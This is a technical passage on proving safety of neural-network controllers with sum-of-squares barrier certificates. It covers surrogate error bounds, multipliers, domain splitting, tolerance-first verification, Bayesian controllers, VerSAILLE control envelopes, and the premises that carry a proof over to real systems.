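LB = 0.908x² − 0.192x⁴ − 2xe.

A constant λ was enough for the line, but it cannot work here. At x = 0 the third SOS condition requires λ to be negative. At x = 3 and e = 0.23, LB is −8.76 and B is −8, so the condition requires λ to be greater than 1.09. With λ = 0.192x² − 0.3, ψ = 3 and φ = 0, the expression before subtracting ε₁ becomes

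3(e − x/3)² + 0.083x² + 0.141,

to three decimals, so the proof succeeds.

The multiplier ψ can also lose part of the margin. Let a = ∇B·g. If ψ is constant, the smallest value of ae + ψe² over all e is −a²/(4ψ). The SOS condition then charges

a²/(4ψ) + ψμ²

for the error, when the true cost is μ|a|. The two are equal only where |a| = 2ψμ. Where |a| is twice that size the charge is 25% too high, and where it is four times that size the charge is more than double the true cost. In the earlier certificate with ψ = 4, the charge at x = 1 was 0.5416 and the true cost 0.54, so almost nothing was lost. On a barrier where |a| varies widely, ψ has to vary with the state.

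*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same completed square for disturbances in a robot's control input. Its barrier condition subtracts a², which corresponds to ψ = 1/4. The remaining term, μ²/4, enlarges the set that the guarantee covers.

Experiments on other systems show that the degree of the multipliers can decide whether a proof is useful. In *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Amorese and Lahijanian (2025) computed lower bounds on the probability that a noisy system with known linear dynamics stays safe. In their harder three-dimensional problem, raising the multipliers from degree 4 to 12 increased the lower bound from 0 to 0.18 for a barrier of degree 12, while the computation time rose from 7 to 42 seconds. In the harder two-dimensional problem, raising the multipliers from degree 12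 to 24 increased the bound from 0.300 to 0.412 for a barrier of degree 28, and the computation took less time. But multipliers of degree 28 and above caused numerical instability.

### The tolerance of a published barrier

Yang and colleagues print both the first surrogate and the first barrier, B₀, for their Van der Pol system, so a reader can calculate the barrier's tolerance. The control acts only on x₂′, so the tolerance at each state is L₀B₀ divided by |∂B₀/∂x₂|. Along B₀ = 0 within the domain, this ratio is smallest near (−0.04, −0.56):

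- L₀B₀ is about 1.87,
- |∂B₀/∂x₂| is about 17.6, and
- the ratio is about 0.107.

The ratio has a second low point of about 0.110 near (0.68, −0.89). L₀B₀ is 2.80 there, 50% larger than at the first low point, but B₀ is also steeper in the direction of the control.

B₀ could tolerate more than twice the assumed error bound of 0.05, but it did not cover the required starting disc, whose squared radius is 1.21.

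B₀ was not the best quadratic barrier for the first surrogate, as mixing it with B₁ shows. B₁ is the barrier that the same search found after SRLBC retrained the network. Both barriers are negative on the unsafe disc, so any weighted average of them is also negative there.

| Barrier | Squared radius of a starting disc where it is non-negative | Tolerance with the first surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| B₀ | 0.811 | 0.107 |
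| ¾B₀ + ¼B₁ | about 0.91 | about 0.089 |
| B₁ | at least 1.21 | 0.020 |

The mixture proves safety for a disc about 13% larger in area, using the same surrogate and the same μ of 0.05, so the error bound did not cause this part of the shortfall. Low-degree multipliers may have caused it, or PENBMI may have found only a local optimum. Yang and colleagues do not give the multiplier degrees for this example.

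The error bound does matter for the full disc. B₁ covers it, but its tolerance of 0.020 is less than μ = 0.05. Another barrier might cover the disc with more tolerance, but among these three the tolerance falls as the disc grows.

### The price of a higher degree

A higher-degree surrogate can lower μ, but makes the semidefinite program larger. For a polynomial of degree 2s in N variables, the Gram matrix has C(N + s, s) rows. In a system with six state variables, a quadratic barrier B and a constant control direction g, the error e is a seventh variable, and the term ∇B·g·p has degree one higher than p.

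| Degree of p | Degree of the Lie derivative | Rows of the Gram matrix | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 330 |
| 5 | 6 | 120 | 1,716 |
| 7 | 8 | 330 | 6,435 |

The table assumes that the plant's terms do not raise the degree further. Many semidefinite solvers repeatedly factorise a matrix with one row per equation. If that matrix is dense, the work grows with the cube of its size, so going from degree 3 to degree 7 multiplies the work by about 7,400.

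Splitting the domain can take much less computation. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box gives 64 smaller boxes. If B is fixed, each box is a separate problem of the smallest size in the table. The factorisations for all 64 together take about 1% of the work for degree 7. For a smooth network, the error of a well-chosen cubic on each box falls to roughly a sixteenth of its value on the original box. This advantage shrinks if the solver also has to find B.

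Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared the two options on a neural controller. Their plant was a discrete-time Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables and an outside disturbance. They replaced the controller with Bernstein polynomials and used SOS to search for an invariant set, a set that trajectories never leave once inside. The error bounds are for control inputs scaled to between −1 and 1.

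| Surrogate | Error bound | Invariant set found | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 in each variable | 0.27 | empty | not given |
| One polynomial, degree 5 in each variable | 0.169 | not given | not given |
| One polynomial, degree 7 in each variable | 0.163 | small | 41 |
| Three polynomials of degree 3, one for each part of the domain | 0.102 | much larger | about 2 |

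Raising the degree from 5 to 7 barely changed the error bound, as expected from the slow convergence of Bernstein polynomials. A polynomial of degree 7 in each of two variables has total degree 14. In discrete time, the SOS condition evaluates the unknown function at the next state, which multiplies the function's degree by the surrogate's. Even if the function is quadratic, the condition has degree 28 with the larger surrogate and degree 12 with the smaller one, which has total degree 6. With one disturbance variable, the Gram matrices have 680 and 84 rows, respectively.

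The three-part version still used the largest of the three error bounds everywhere, so separate bounds might have given a larger set. The way the error was handled may also have made the result more conservative. The printed formula adds the controller's error to the outside disturbance, which acts on x₂ without scaling, but the plant multiplies the control input by the time step of 0.05. For a controller with outputs between −1 and 1, applying the formula literally would overstate the effect of the error twentyfold.

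Simulations suggest that the final sets had some safety margin. Wang, Huang and Zhu simulated a system that switches between two controllers according to their invariant sets, and no run became unsafe when they doubled the disturbance assumed in the proof. But the simulated disturbance was random, so these runs don't show that the system would withstand the worst disturbance of that size.

### Diminishing returns from splitting

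Chaubey and colleagues measured how much additional splitting helps in systems without a neural controller. They replaced the sine and cosine of a vehicle's heading with straight lines on equal sectors of the circle, and searched for the controller and the barrier together. Increasing the number of sectors from 4 to 16 reduced the largest error from 0.21 to 0.019.

| Model | States certified, 4 sectors | States certified, 16 sectors | States certified, exact substitution | Time for 4 and 16 sectors (minutes) |
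|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle, 5 state variables | 45.3% | 51.1% | 55.9% | 6.1 and 32.8 |
| Planar multirotor, 6 state variables | 49.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% | 35.4 and 170.3 |

Reducing the error elevenfold increased the share of states certified by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points, and the computation took about five times as long. Each sector needs four barrier conditions, one for each combination of extreme errors in the sine and cosine, so the number of conditions rose from 16 to 64.

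Approximation accounts for only part of the remaining gap to the exact version. The exact version also writes the barrier in terms of the sine and cosine, so the search covers a different set of functions.

These systems are well suited to splitting because the approximated functions depend on only one coordinate. A neural controller usually depends on every state variable, so its domain may need splitting in every direction. It makes sense to start splitting where μ|∇B·g| takes up most of L₀B. For the first Van der Pol barrier, these places are near (−0.04, −0.56) and (0.68, −0.89). At (1.5, −0.91), also on the barrier, the tolerance is about 0.54, so a rough approximation is enough.

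### Separate upper and lower polynomials

A single μ forces the bounds above and below the surrogate to have the same shape and a constant distance between them. The proof can instead use two polynomials with p_low(x) ≤ k(x) ≤ p_up(x). The control input u becomes a variable of the SOS program, and the inequality

(p_up(x) − u)(u − p_low(x)) ≥ 0

replaces μ² − e² ≥ 0.

At each state of the barrier, only one of the two polynomials matters. In the running example, a larger control input at x = 1 pushes the state towards the unsafe set, so the proof needs a tight upper bound there and can accept a loose lower bound. One valid upper bound on the domain from −1.5 to 1.5 is

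p_up(x) = −1.52 − 0.84(x − 1) + 0.73(x − 1)².

The upper bound p_up is almost exact at x = 1. The lower bound p_low(x) = −p_up(−x) is equally tight at x = −1, where the proof uses it. The worst velocity at x = 1 improves from −0.105 to −0.48, close to the true −0.523. The lower bound at x = 1 is −3.08, far below the network's output of −1.52, but this does not weaken the proof because a lower control input pushes the state inwards.

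Linear upper and lower bounds would not have helped, because the lowest line that stays above the network's output on the whole domain equals −1.12 at x = 1, the same as the surrogate −1.375x plus its true error. Quadratic bounds work because they can curve to touch the network's output at the barrier.

This remedy has two drawbacks. First, the product of the two quadratics has degree 4 in x, whereas μ² − e² does not involve x. Second, the designer has to know roughly where the barrier lies to choose the bounds. One option is to find a first barrier with a constant μ, tighten the bounds around it, and search again.

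Mazouz and colleagues compared constant bounds with linear upper and lower bounds on each region of a domain, for networks that predict a system's next state. These are their proven probabilities of safety, which appear to cover a single time step:

| System and network | Regions | Constant bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 layer | 120 | 0.468 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum, 1 layer | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 |
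| Pendulum, 5 layers | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 |
| Cart and pole, 1 layer | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 |

For the small pendulum network, linear bounds on 120 regions gave a better result than constant bounds on 480 and took a quarter of the time. Linear bounds helped much less for the five-layer network, possibly because they become looser as they pass through more layers. With the same number of regions, the two methods took a similar amount of time, so linear bounds are usually the better choice.

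### Smoother controllers

Training a controller that is easier to approximate lowers μ directly, but the smoother controller must still be strong enough to keep the system safe. Halving the output of the running example's network halves all its approximation errors. But the closed loop then becomes x′ = x − tanh(x), so every non-zero state moves away from the origin and the system is unsafe.

The surrogate's error depends more on how sharply the network bends than on how steep it is. A linear controller has no approximation error, however steep it is. The controller u = −4 tanh(x/2) has the same slope at the origin as −2 tanh(x) but bends more gently. On the domain from −1.5 to 1.5, the line −1.766x approximates it with an error below 0.11, and the worst velocity at x = 1 is −0.656. The improvement requires a stronger actuator, because the largest control input on the domain rises from 1.81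 to 2.54.

Steepness matters more when proving μ with a grid, which is why Huang and colleagues trained a less steep copy of their cart-and-pendulum controller.

Retraining, as in SRLBC, can also increase L₀B by making the network apply stronger control near the barrier. A lower μ and a higher L₀B both make the inequality easier to satisfy, but a sharp change in control near the barrier may improve one and worsen the other.

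## Finding the tolerance first and then checking the network

So far the error bound has come first: prove μ for a trained network, then search for a barrier that tolerates it. If that search fails, it does not show how much smaller μ would have to be. The steps also work in the reverse order:

1. Fit a polynomial p to the network without proving any error bound.
2. Find the largest γ for which a barrier proves safety for every controller within γ of p.
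3. Prove that the network stays within γ of p on the domain.

Step 2 uses the same SOS program with an error variable, but replaces the known bound μ with γ, which the solver maximises.

### Maximising γ by hand

In the running example, take p = −1.375x and B = 1 − x², and set φ = 0 and λ = −c for a constant c. Before subtracting ε₁, the third SOS expression is

(0.75 − c)x² − 2xe + ψe² + (c − ψγ²).

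The first three terms are SOS if (0.75 − c)ψ ≥ 1, and the constant is positive if γ² < c/ψ. The smallest allowed ψ is 1/(0.75 − c), which gives γ² < c(0.75 − c). The right-hand side is largest at c = 0.375, so γ can take any value below 0.375. This matches the tolerance found earlier from the Lie derivative, so using constant multipliers does not reduce the tolerance here. The proven error of 0.27 is below this limit.

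The tolerance can be slightly larger if the solver can also move the barrier. For B = r² − x², the limit on the tolerance is 0.375r. Since r can approach 1.2, where the unsafe states begin, the tolerance can approach 0.45.

Maximising γ adds another product of unknowns, ψγ². A user can avoid this product by fixing γ, testing whether a certificate exists, and repeating with a larger or smaller value. This search works because a certificate for one γ also holds for every smaller one. A solver that stops at a local optimum returns a smaller γ than necessary. The safety proof is still valid, but the network then has to pass a stricter check.

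### Retraining without a new safety proof

The safety proof covers every continuous controller in the band p(x) ± γ, so a retrained network needs only a new inclusion check (step 3). For example, if retraining changes the controller from −2 tanh(x) to −2.1 tanh(x), the new controller differs from −1.375x by at most 0.31 on the domain, so the old certificate still covers it.

Knowing γ also makes the inclusion check easier, because the error bound no longer has to be tight. The earlier grid used 301 samples to prove μ = 0.27. With γ = 0.374, 43 samples are enough, because the largest sampled error (0.252) plus the margin for states between samples (0.121) is 0.373, which is below γ.

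### Safe networks outside the band

The drawback is that a band around a poor p can exclude a safe network. With the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial, −1.207x, as the centre, no barrier tolerates an error above 0.25, but −2 tanh(x) differs from this line by up to 0.365. For positive x, the difference is largest at x = 0.74. The network fails the check there because it pushes the state towards the origin more strongly than the band allows, even though the stronger push is protective.

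A good p does not always prevent this. The controller −2.5 tanh(x) pushes inwards more strongly than the original network at every non-zero state, but it differs from −1.375x by up to 0.56, and no barrier tolerates an error that large around that line.

Some checks fail only because they cover the whole domain. The line −1.91x, which was fitted to states near the origin, has a tolerance of 0.91 with B = 1 − x². The network differs from it by 1.05 at x = 1.5, so the check fails. But condition 3 of the barrier theorem concerns only the states where B = 0. At those states, x = ±1, the difference is 0.39, which is within the tolerance. Since step 2 has already produced B, step 3 can check only a thin layer around the set where B = 0.

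One can also clamp the network's output to the band while the system runs. The clamped controller is continuous and always stays within the band, so the proof covers it without any inclusion check. But clamping changes the controller and may make it worse. For example, clamping −2.5 tanh(x) would weaken its inward push.

### Bayesian neural controllers

Zeng and colleagues use the reverse order for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Drawing a value for every weight gives an ordinary network. The distributions are usually Gaussian, so extreme weights are possible, and some of them may make the controller unsafe. Zeng and colleagues therefore look for a safe weight set, which guarantees that the system stays safe as long as the controller uses only weights from it.

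A safe control set connects the network's weights to the safety proof. It assigns each state a set of allowed inputs, and any continuous controller that always chooses from these sets keeps the system safe. Here the allowed inputs at state x are the interval from p(x) − γ to p(x) + γ.

To find p, they set every weight to its mean and fit a polynomial to the resulting network by least squares. PENBMI then searches for a barrier and the largest γ together. The last stage builds the safe weight set:

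1. Draw a weight vector and form a box around it, with a width proportional to each weight's standard deviation.
2. Divide the domain into cells.
3. In each cell, check that every network in the weight box stays within γ of p.
4. Keep the box if all cells pass, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat for up to 5,000 draws. The union of the kept boxes is the safe weight set.

Step 3 uses the earlier grid method to check that, in each cell, the error at the centre plus the Lipschitz margin is at most γ. Both terms must be large enough to cover every network in the weight box, so a wider box needs a larger γ.

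Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a 2021 method by Lechner and colleagues for discrete-time systems. The older method uses a single box around the mean weights. It trains a second neural network as a safety certificate and checks it by mixed-integer linear programming. When the box grows, the method restarts its search for a certificate. In the table, σ is a weight's standard deviation.

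| System | Random weights | γ | Half-width of central box, new and old | Probability of central box, new and old | Probability of all kept boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | from second layer | 0.5 | 2.0σ and 2σ | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Unstable linear system | all | 0.4 | 2.3σ and 0.5σ | 0.12 and 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | from second layer | 0.8 | 2.4σ and 2σ | 0.76 and 0.45 | 0.96 |
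| Pendulum | all | 1.8 | 2.4σ and 1.5σ | 0.20 and 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | from second layer | 0.2 | 3.4σ and 2.0σ | 0.99 and 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | all | 0.5 | 3.0σ and 1.5σ | 0.71 and 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.95 |

The new central box is at least as wide in every case, and more than four times as wide in one. The difference looks far larger in the probabilities because they multiply over the weights. A probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ fits a network with 97 random weights. Each weight lies within half a standard deviation of its mean with probability 0.383, so all 97 do with probability 0.383⁹⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹.

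Six nonlinear systems tested how the method scales. Their controllers had one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons.

| System | State variables | γ | Probability of central box | Probability of all kept boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Academic 3D | 3 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Chesi 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
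| LALO20 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

All six used a quadratic p, and all but Academic 3D used a quadratic barrier. Zeng and colleagues give no running times in these comparisons, but they say that dividing the state space into cells is the main obstacle to efficiency.

A probability of 0.95 is the chance that one random draw of weights lands in the safe set, not the fraction of time that the system is safe. A controller that draws its weights once and keeps them is safe with probability at least 0.95. If it draws new weights 100 times, the probability that every draw lands in the set is about 0.6%. To get the full guarantee, the controller has to reject every draw outside the set.

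Values of γ are also hard to compare across systems, because γ has the same units as the control input. Expressing the input of the running example in units ten times smaller would change γ from 0.375 to 3.75 without making the system safer. Dividing γ by the size of the control input gives a more useful measure. In the running example, the network's output reaches 1.81 on the domain, so the tolerance is about 21% of that value. Even for one system, γ depends on the choice of p. It was 0.8 for one pendulum controller and 1.8 for the other.

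### VerSAILLE and control envelopes

The allowed inputs can form a set other than a band around a polynomial. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. Its method, VerSAILLE, proves the envelope safe and then checks the network against it.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a car at distance d from a wall. At least every T seconds, the controller chooses a velocity v, which is positive when the car moves away from the wall. The envelope allows any v with d + Tv > 0. The car then cannot reach the wall before the next decision, and the same argument applies after every decision, so the guarantee has no time limit. The remaining step is to check that the network's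 output satisfies d + Tv > 0 for every d > 0. The envelope has no upper limit on v, so no speed away from the wall can make a network fail the check.

For harder systems, VerSAILLE works in three steps:

1. An engineer proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that remains true as the system runs and plays a similar role to B ≥ 0.
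2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether a given action is allowed in a given state.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action violates the formula. If there is none, the safety proof carries over to the network.

These formulas often contain polynomials. In cruise control, for example, the distance needed to brake from speed v with deceleration b is v²/(2b). Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues developed an algorithm called Mosaic for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Mosaic adds linear approximations of the polynomial conditions and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region where the network equals a single linear function plus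 a constant. It substitutes that function into the original polynomial condition, and an SMT solver determines whether the violation is real. The algorithm is complete, meaning it reports "unsafe" exactly when a violating state exists.

Mosaic could also check the inclusion for a ReLU network without Lipschitz constants, since |k(x) − p(x)| ≤ γ is a polynomial condition on the state and the network's output. This approach would not work for the tanh neuron, which is not piecewise linear.

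The main test was on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The system has eight networks of 270 ReLU neurons each, one for each instruction the pilot might have last received. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, and checked all eight networks against it for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Two passed, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. One of these proofs needed the exact polynomial step because the linear approximation alone gave false counterexamples. The other six were unsafe, and Mosaic listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one case the network's output was an instruction to descend while the pilot was climbing, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

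The two positive results do not cover the advisory that there is no conflict, and a less exhaustive search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was not in level flight.

VerSAILLE avoids the problem of a badly centred band, but someone has to supply the envelope. *CESAR* (2023) partly automates this. For a train that can accelerate or brake, it computes the condition under which accelerating is still safe. The SOS approach needs less expert input but can describe only a band.

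### One safety proof for two car controllers

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a car following another on a highway. Their safety proof holds for all values of reaction time, braking power and the other parameters that meet the stated constraints. They used the proof to check two networks.

The first network failed the check, which found 14,917 regions of counterexamples. A smaller network, trained on simulations in which other cars braked hard more often, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking car ahead, but the check still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead. Retraining meant repeating only the network check, which took 1.9 hours.

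A network that fails the check can still run behind a monitor that overrides forbidden actions, much like clamping the network's output to a band. When the car ahead braked, the car controlled by the first network crashed in 99.6% of runs without a monitor and in none with one.

### Envelopes with no tolerance

A control envelope can be safe and still have a tolerance of zero. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, consider a robot that can only stand still or move towards a wall. If it chooses its speed so that it stops short of the wall or just touches it, the exact system is safe. But once the robot is at the wall, any positive error in its speed causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can add up over many decisions. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem.

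The cruise control envelope from the VerSAILLE paper had the same weakness because it relied on applying the maximum braking force exactly. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the same network safe with an error of up to 1.0 in its acceleration output. The network check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes when no error was allowed.

They use the tolerance to choose how precisely a chip has to compute the network's output. For the robot with reverse motion, a tolerance of 0.25 let them use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32, which cut the computation from 68 clock cycles to 30. In a band proof, the same γ has to cover both the network's distance from p and any later error in the control input. In the running example, a tolerance just below 0.375 and a proven distance of 0.27 leave about 0.1 for such errors.

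### Joining the two proofs by machine

VerSAILLE uses separate programs for the safety proof and the network check, and its users combine the results on paper. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Users write the condition on the network once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both a network verifier and a theorem prover.

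Their example is a car in a crosswind, and its condition is a band of the same form as p ± γ. If x₀ is the current position reading and x₁ the previous one, the network's change in velocity must satisfy

|k(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings are at most 3.25 in size. The centre of the band is p = x₁ − 2x₀, and the tolerance is 1.25. Substituting this rule into the car's equations shows where the number comes from. The position after the next step is the sum of three terms:

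- the change in wind speed, at most 1 in size,
- the sensor errors, at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and
- the network's deviation from p, less than 1.25.

The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre of the road. With a sensor error of at most 0.25, its readings stay within 3.25, so the condition applies again at the next step.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle to check a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The condition is an upper limit instead of a band: the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose must not exceed the toxic level. A proof in the theorem prover Rocq shows that any dosing rule that meets this condition keeps the concentration in a simplified patient model below that level indefinitely. Because there is no lower limit, a network that never gave a dose would also pass.

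## When the proof holds for the real network

A barrier proof for a polynomial inclusion is a theorem about polynomials. Carrying its result over to a physical system with a neural controller takes a further argument, which has six premises:

1. At every state of the domain, the network's output differs from p(x) by at most μ.
2. A single barrier B, which depends only on the state, meets the barrier conditions for every error between −μ and μ.
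3. Trajectories from the starting set stay in the domain.
4. B and the closed loop are smooth enough for the barrier theorem, and LB is strictly positive wherever B = 0.
5. The deployed plant and controller follow the equation x′ = f(x, k(x)).
6. The sum-of-squares identities behind the certificate hold exactly.

Conclusion: no trajectory of the real system goes from a starting state to an unsafe one.

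Let x(t) be a trajectory of the system under the real network k, and let e(t) = k(x(t)) − p(x(t)). Then x′ = f(x, p(x) + e(t)). As long as the state is in the domain, e(t) lies between −μ and μ, so the certificate applies and B cannot become negative along the trajectory.

The premises are sufficient for safety but not necessary. If one of them fails, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe.

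### A bump between samples

Suppose the controller in the running example has three additional ReLU neurons, which contribute

150 · (ReLU(x − 0.996) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.004)).

This is a triangular bump that rises to 0.6 at x = 1 and is zero outside the interval from 0.996 to 1.004. Suppose someone divides the domain into 300 cells of width 0.01 and compares the network with p = −1.375x at the centre of each. The bump is zero at the nearest centres, 0.995 and 1.005, so the largest sampled error is still about 0.25 and μ = 0.27 looks correct.

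At x = 1, however, the error is now 0.452, and the state moves outwards at a speed of 0.077. The Lie derivative of B = 1 − x² there is −0.154, so B is not a barrier certificate for this network.

The system is still safe because trajectories start between −0.5 and 0.5 and move towards the origin, so they never reach the bump. The barrier B = 0.81 − x² proves this because it equals zero at ±0.9, where the original bound of 0.27 still holds.

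Safety is easier to preserve in one dimension because a trajectory to the unsafe set would have to pass through every state between 0.5 and 1.2. In two dimensions, a trajectory can cross the barrier curve at a small bump and continue on the other side, where the certificate doesn't guarantee safety.

A proven Lipschitz constant prevents this mistake. The bump has slopes of 150, so any valid constant for the network is at least 150. The grid method then adds a margin of about 0.76 to the sampled error and returns μ ≈ 1.01. No barrier works with an error bound that large here, so the search fails. A network verifier that proves the bound over whole boxes of states would also detect the bump.

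Sampling causes the same problem elsewhere in control engineering. Katsamaki and Rouillier (2026), in *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control*, consider a lightly damped oscillator that amplifies vibrations at its resonant frequency by a factor of about 500. When they sampled the amplification factor at 200 frequencies, the largest value was 22, because the resonance is narrower than the gap between samples.

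### Errors that change with the state

In the running example, a constant outward push is the worst possible error. This is not true in general, as an oscillator shows:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + e.

Suppose the starting states form the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin, every state at distance 1 or more is unsafe, and μ = 0.1. With a constant error e, the state moves in a circle around (e, 0), so it never gets further than 0.7 from the origin. Testing any number of constant errors, including the two extremes, would suggest that the system is safe.

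Now let the error be e = 0.1 tanh(x₂), which also stays within the bound. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

2x₂e = 0.2 x₂ tanh(x₂),

which is never negative. The error always pushes in the direction of motion, like someone pushing a swing, and so it keeps adding energy. A trajectory that starts at distance 0.5 reaches the unsafe set after about 16 units of time, or two and a half oscillations.

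A proof can make the same mistake as these tests if B may depend on e. Add some damping, so that x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.05x₂ + e, and consider

B = 0.5 − (x₁ − e)² − x₂² − 0.05(x₁ − e)x₂.

For every constant e between −0.1 and 0.1, this function satisfies all three barrier conditions. Its Lie derivative is 0.025 wherever B = 0. But the error 0.1 tanh(x₂) adds more energy than the damping removes, and the state reaches the unsafe set after about 36 units of time. The Lie derivative was calculated with e fixed, so it omits the change in B caused by changes in e.

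The fix is to require one B(x) for all errors, as the SOS program does. Yang and colleagues describe the error as a bounded parameter, but their proof covers varying errors as well as constant ones because their barrier contains only the state variables. Zeng and colleagues explicitly require a uniform barrier certificate, meaning one that works for every controller in the band.

### Leaving the domain

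Yang and colleagues define safety only up to the time a trajectory first leaves the domain, even if it later returns. Wu and colleagues instead assume that trajectories never leave the domain.

Without such an assumption, a certificate can be formally correct and useless. Take the plant from the running example without any control, x′ = x, with the domain |x| ≤ 1.5, and let the unsafe states be |x| ≥ 2. The function B = 3 − x² is positive on the starting states and negative on the unsafe ones. It equals zero only at about ±1.73, outside the domain, so the condition on the Lie derivative has nothing to check. The SOS program accepts it too. With λ = −7 and φ = 9, the third expression before subtracting ε₁ is

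−2x² + 7(3 − x²) − 9(2.25 − x²) = 0.75.

Yet the state grows from 0.5 to 2 in about 1.4 units of time.

This happens in Yang and colleagues' Van der Pol example as well. The starting region they certified for their first network contains the state (2.4, 0). The plant's cubic term and the first surrogate both push this state to the right, and the trajectory leaves the domain through its right edge, x₁ = 3, after about 0.7 units of time. No controller within 0.05 of that surrogate prevents this. The trajectory avoids the unsafe disc while it is in the domain, so the system counts as safe by their definition. But after the state leaves the domain, the cubic term would drive it to infinity in finite time if there were no control.

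One repair is to treat the edge of the domain as unsafe. If B is also negative on the whole edge, a trajectory cannot reach it without first crossing the barrier. For a domain described by h ≥ 0, the extra condition is that −B − τh − ε₂ is SOS, where τ may be any polynomial because h = 0 on the edge. In the running example, h = 2.25 − x², and τ = −1 gives

−(1 − x²) + (2.25 − x²) = 1.25,

so the certificate B = 1 − x² keeps the state in the domain forever. The first Van der Pol network cannot pass this test with its certified starting region, because some trajectories really do leave. The options there are a smaller starting region, a larger domain with a new error bound, or a different controller.

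### Strictness and smoothness

In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) state the barrier theorem with a non-strict inequality, so the earlier counterexample, x′ = 1 with B = −x³, meets their conditions. Their training makes such a barrier unlikely because it rewards derivatives that are clearly on the right side of zero, but their final check would still accept one.

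The SOS program proves more than the theorem needs. Its third condition implies LB ≥ λB at every state of the domain, including those where B is not zero. Along a trajectory, it follows that

B(x(t)) ≥ B(x(0)) · exp(∫λ dt),

where the integral runs from 0 to t. If B is non-negative at the start, it therefore stays non-negative. This holds even with ε₁ = 0, so strictness matters mainly for methods that check the Lie derivative only where B = 0. The counterexample fails the stronger condition, which would require λ ≥ 3/x for every small positive x, and no polynomial grows that fast near zero.

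Smoothness is rarely a problem for B, which is a polynomial, or for tanh and ReLU networks, which are continuous. It can be a problem for a controller that chooses from a list of actions or rounds its output to a few levels. As an extreme case, suppose the controller in the running example outputs −1.375 at exactly x = 1, 1.375 at x = −1, and 0 everywhere else. The velocity points inwards at the two zeros of B = 1 − x², so a check at those two states succeeds. But the state passes through x = 1 without slowing down, because the controller acts for only an instant.

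For a controller with jumps, the error bound has to hold in a neighbourhood of the barrier as well as on it. The inequality LB ≥ λB then still guarantees safety, because it holds for every error within the bound, however suddenly the error changes.

### Sampling, sensors and the plant

The equation u = k(x) describes a controller that reacts continuously and instantly. A digital controller reads the state, computes an output and holds it until the next reading. Yang and colleagues' training procedure also uses one control input per time step, but their safety proof is about the continuous version.

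A controller that updates too slowly can make a safe system unsafe. In the running example, if the state starts at x = 0.5, the control input is −2 tanh(0.5) ≈ −0.92. If the controller holds this input for 1.7 units of time, the state passes through the origin and reaches −1.40, well into the unsafe set.

The certificate can cover sampling if the error bound includes the drift between readings. Let s be the time of the last reading. At time t, the difference between the actual control input and the surrogate is

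k(x(s)) − p(x(t)) = [k(x(s)) − k(x(t))] + [k(x(t)) − p(x(t))].

The size of the first bracket is at most L times the distance the state has moved since the reading, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The size of the second is at most μ.

In the running example, the error bound is 0.27 and the tolerance is 0.375, which leaves 0.105 for the drift. With L = 2, the state may move at most 0.0525 between readings. Until the state first crosses the barrier, it satisfies |x| ≤ 1 and the control input is at most 1.523 in size, so the speed is at most 2.523. The certificate therefore allows a sampling period of about 0.0525/2.523 ≈ 0.02.

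A direct calculation shows that this one-dimensional system stays safe for any period up to ln 3, or about 1.1, which is more than fifty times the certificate's limit. The limit is this conservative because the certificate assumes that the surrogate error, the drift and the speed all take their worst values at once.

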